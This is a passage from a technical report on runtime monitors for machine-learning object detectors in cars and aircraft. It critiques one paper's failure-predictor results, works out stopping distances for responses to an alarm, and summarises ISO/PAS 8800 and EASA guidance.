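Of 2,626 other frames, 87% lay inside the resulting ODD. The paper compared the monitor on these frames with three standard classifiers that used the same descriptions, and with random alarms. In the first test, any missed object was an error. In the second, only a missed vehicle in the zone directly ahead counted as hazardous.

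| Monitor | Any miss: safety gain | Any miss: availability cost | Hazardous misses: safety gain | Hazardous misses: availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 0.202 | 0.236 | 0.0015 | 0.431 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.185 | 0.208 | 0.0022 | 0.391 |
| Decision tree | 0.193 | 0.206 | 0.0011 | 0.396 |
| Neural network | 0.033 | 0.050 | 0.0048 | 0.769 |
| Fuzzy rules | 0.018 | 0.014 | 0 | 0.032 |

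The paper concludes that the fuzzy-rule monitor improves safety without reducing availability. But a monitor that never raises an alarm doesn't reduce availability either, and this one rarely raises one. It caught about 4% of the frames with any miss and none of those with a hazardous one. Its alarms were still more accurate than random ones would be, since 55% were right in the first test, where about 41% of frames contained a miss.

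Weather, light and type of road may be poor predictors of whether the detector will miss a particular car, which would explain the low safety gain. The paper's explanation, that the detector already operates only in conditions where it is reliable and so has little room to improve, is less likely because the detector misses something in four frames out of ten.

The figures also fail the earlier check that safety gain and residual hazard add up to the same total for every monitor. In the first test, the totals range from 0.396 to 0.475. In the second, the totals for four of the five monitors would fit 13 hazardous frames if that count is divided by all 2,626 frames for two monitors and by about 2,290 for the other two. The smaller number is close to 87% of the frames, the share inside the ODD, so the rows may use different denominators. If so, the neural network caught 11 of the 13 hazardous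 frames but raised an alarm on about 77% of all frames. Either way, 13 frames are too few to rank the monitors.

### What an alarm can trigger

Ferreira and colleagues point out in their survey that most research on monitors ends with the alarm. They describe several possible reactions, each of which requires a certain amount of warning.

The car can brake by itself, which takes the least time but may be unsafe on a motorway. It can also ask a human to take over, which is dangerous when a fast reaction is needed. The distances below are calculated from the speed, assuming a hard stop at 8 m/s², a gentle one at 2 m/s², and a driver who needs five seconds to look up and take control.

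| Reaction | From 50 km/h | From 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Hard stop | 1.7 s, 12 m | 4.2 s, 69 m |
| Gentle stop | 6.9 s, 48 m | 16.7 s, 278 m |
| Driver takes over, then stops hard | 6.7 s, 82 m | 9.2 s, 236 m |

If a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead of a car driving at 50 km/h, only a hard stop helps, and only if the alarm comes almost immediately. A failure predictor that evaluates the current frame warns after the detector has already missed the person. Handing control to a human is therefore a poor response to its warnings. It is a better response to warnings from an ODD or OOD monitor, because fog or the end of a permitted route is often visible well in advance. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, however, Tesla's visibility alert came immediately before the impact or not at all.

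The system can also respond to an alarm by looking again. Ferreira and colleagues mention backup sensors, a second network, or a high-resolution sensor pointed at the doubtful area, which might take too much time or energy to run continuously. The drone's monitor does this when it re-examines each landing area at full resolution. Because a second look doesn't stop the vehicle, the system can tolerate many false alarms. This would suit a monitor such as TRIM, whose alarms were correct only 18% of the time when it caught 95% of the errors.

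Waiting for several frames in a row before reacting also reduces false alarms, but it delays the reaction. At ten frames a second, waiting for three more frames takes 0.3 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels about four metres in that time. In Hawkins's example, the engineers decide how many times the car must detect a stop sign before it acts. The network must detect the sign in 95% of frames from 80 metres away, so that the car can stop without braking hard.

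*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes a flight test in which an aircraft broke off its landing because there were people, represented by puppets, at the landing site. The time available to break off a landing varies greatly during the approach. At 70 metres per second, an aircraft has about 80 seconds left at the outer limit of the runway study's ODD and about two seconds at the inner limit.

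### What the standards ask for

The main document for cars is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It extends ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as built but are not good enough for the situation. A silent miss usually falls under ISO 21448.

ISO/PAS 8800 sets no general limit on misses. According to its introduction, AI applications vary too much and the technology changes too fast for detailed requirements to guarantee an acceptably low risk. Manufacturers instead have to build an assurance argument, or safety case, for the AI parts of the vehicle in each project. Clause 14, on the period after sale, covers technical safety measures in the vehicle, data collection from the field, retraining and renewed approval, and periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument. Ansys, an engineering software company,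 summarises the clause's purpose as finding unexpected behaviour and noticing early when operating conditions drift.

Hawkins restates several of the binding requirements. Developers must identify the safety requirements that support safety during operation, and they must tell the team responsible for the whole vehicle if the AI meets its requirements for only part of the possible inputs. In the stop-sign example, a preliminary step rejects images that are too dark or noisy or that show camera damage, and a rejection can put the vehicle into a safe state. This simple input monitor would not react to a stop sign that the network misses in a clear image.

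*LFA* cites both ISO/PAS 8800 and the EU AI Act as explicitly calling for monitoring while a system runs. ISO/PAS 8800 presents methods for this mainly as guidance. Its August 2024 draft lists out-of-distribution data, monitoring several scores and monitoring a changing environment in an annex marked "informative", which sets no requirements. The introduction also extends the scope to AI used as a safety mechanism, so a learned failure predictor with a safety role would need its own assurance argument, including evidence about the failures it misses. ISO already lists the specification as due for revision.

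In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives guidance in a concept paper on machine learning, which applies the idea of an ODD to the AI component itself. According to Dario and colleagues, EASA also recommends collecting training data that represent this ODD and stresses the need for reliable OOD monitoring. *CoDANN II*, a joint report by EASA and Daedalean, a company that develops vision systems for aircraft, treats OOD detection as part of the safety assessment and applies runtime monitoring to a system that spots other aircraft.

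EASA has since begun to turn its guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA says the proposal responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and provides a framework that could later cover other areas of aviation. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation and EASA's plan for a second proposal in 2026.
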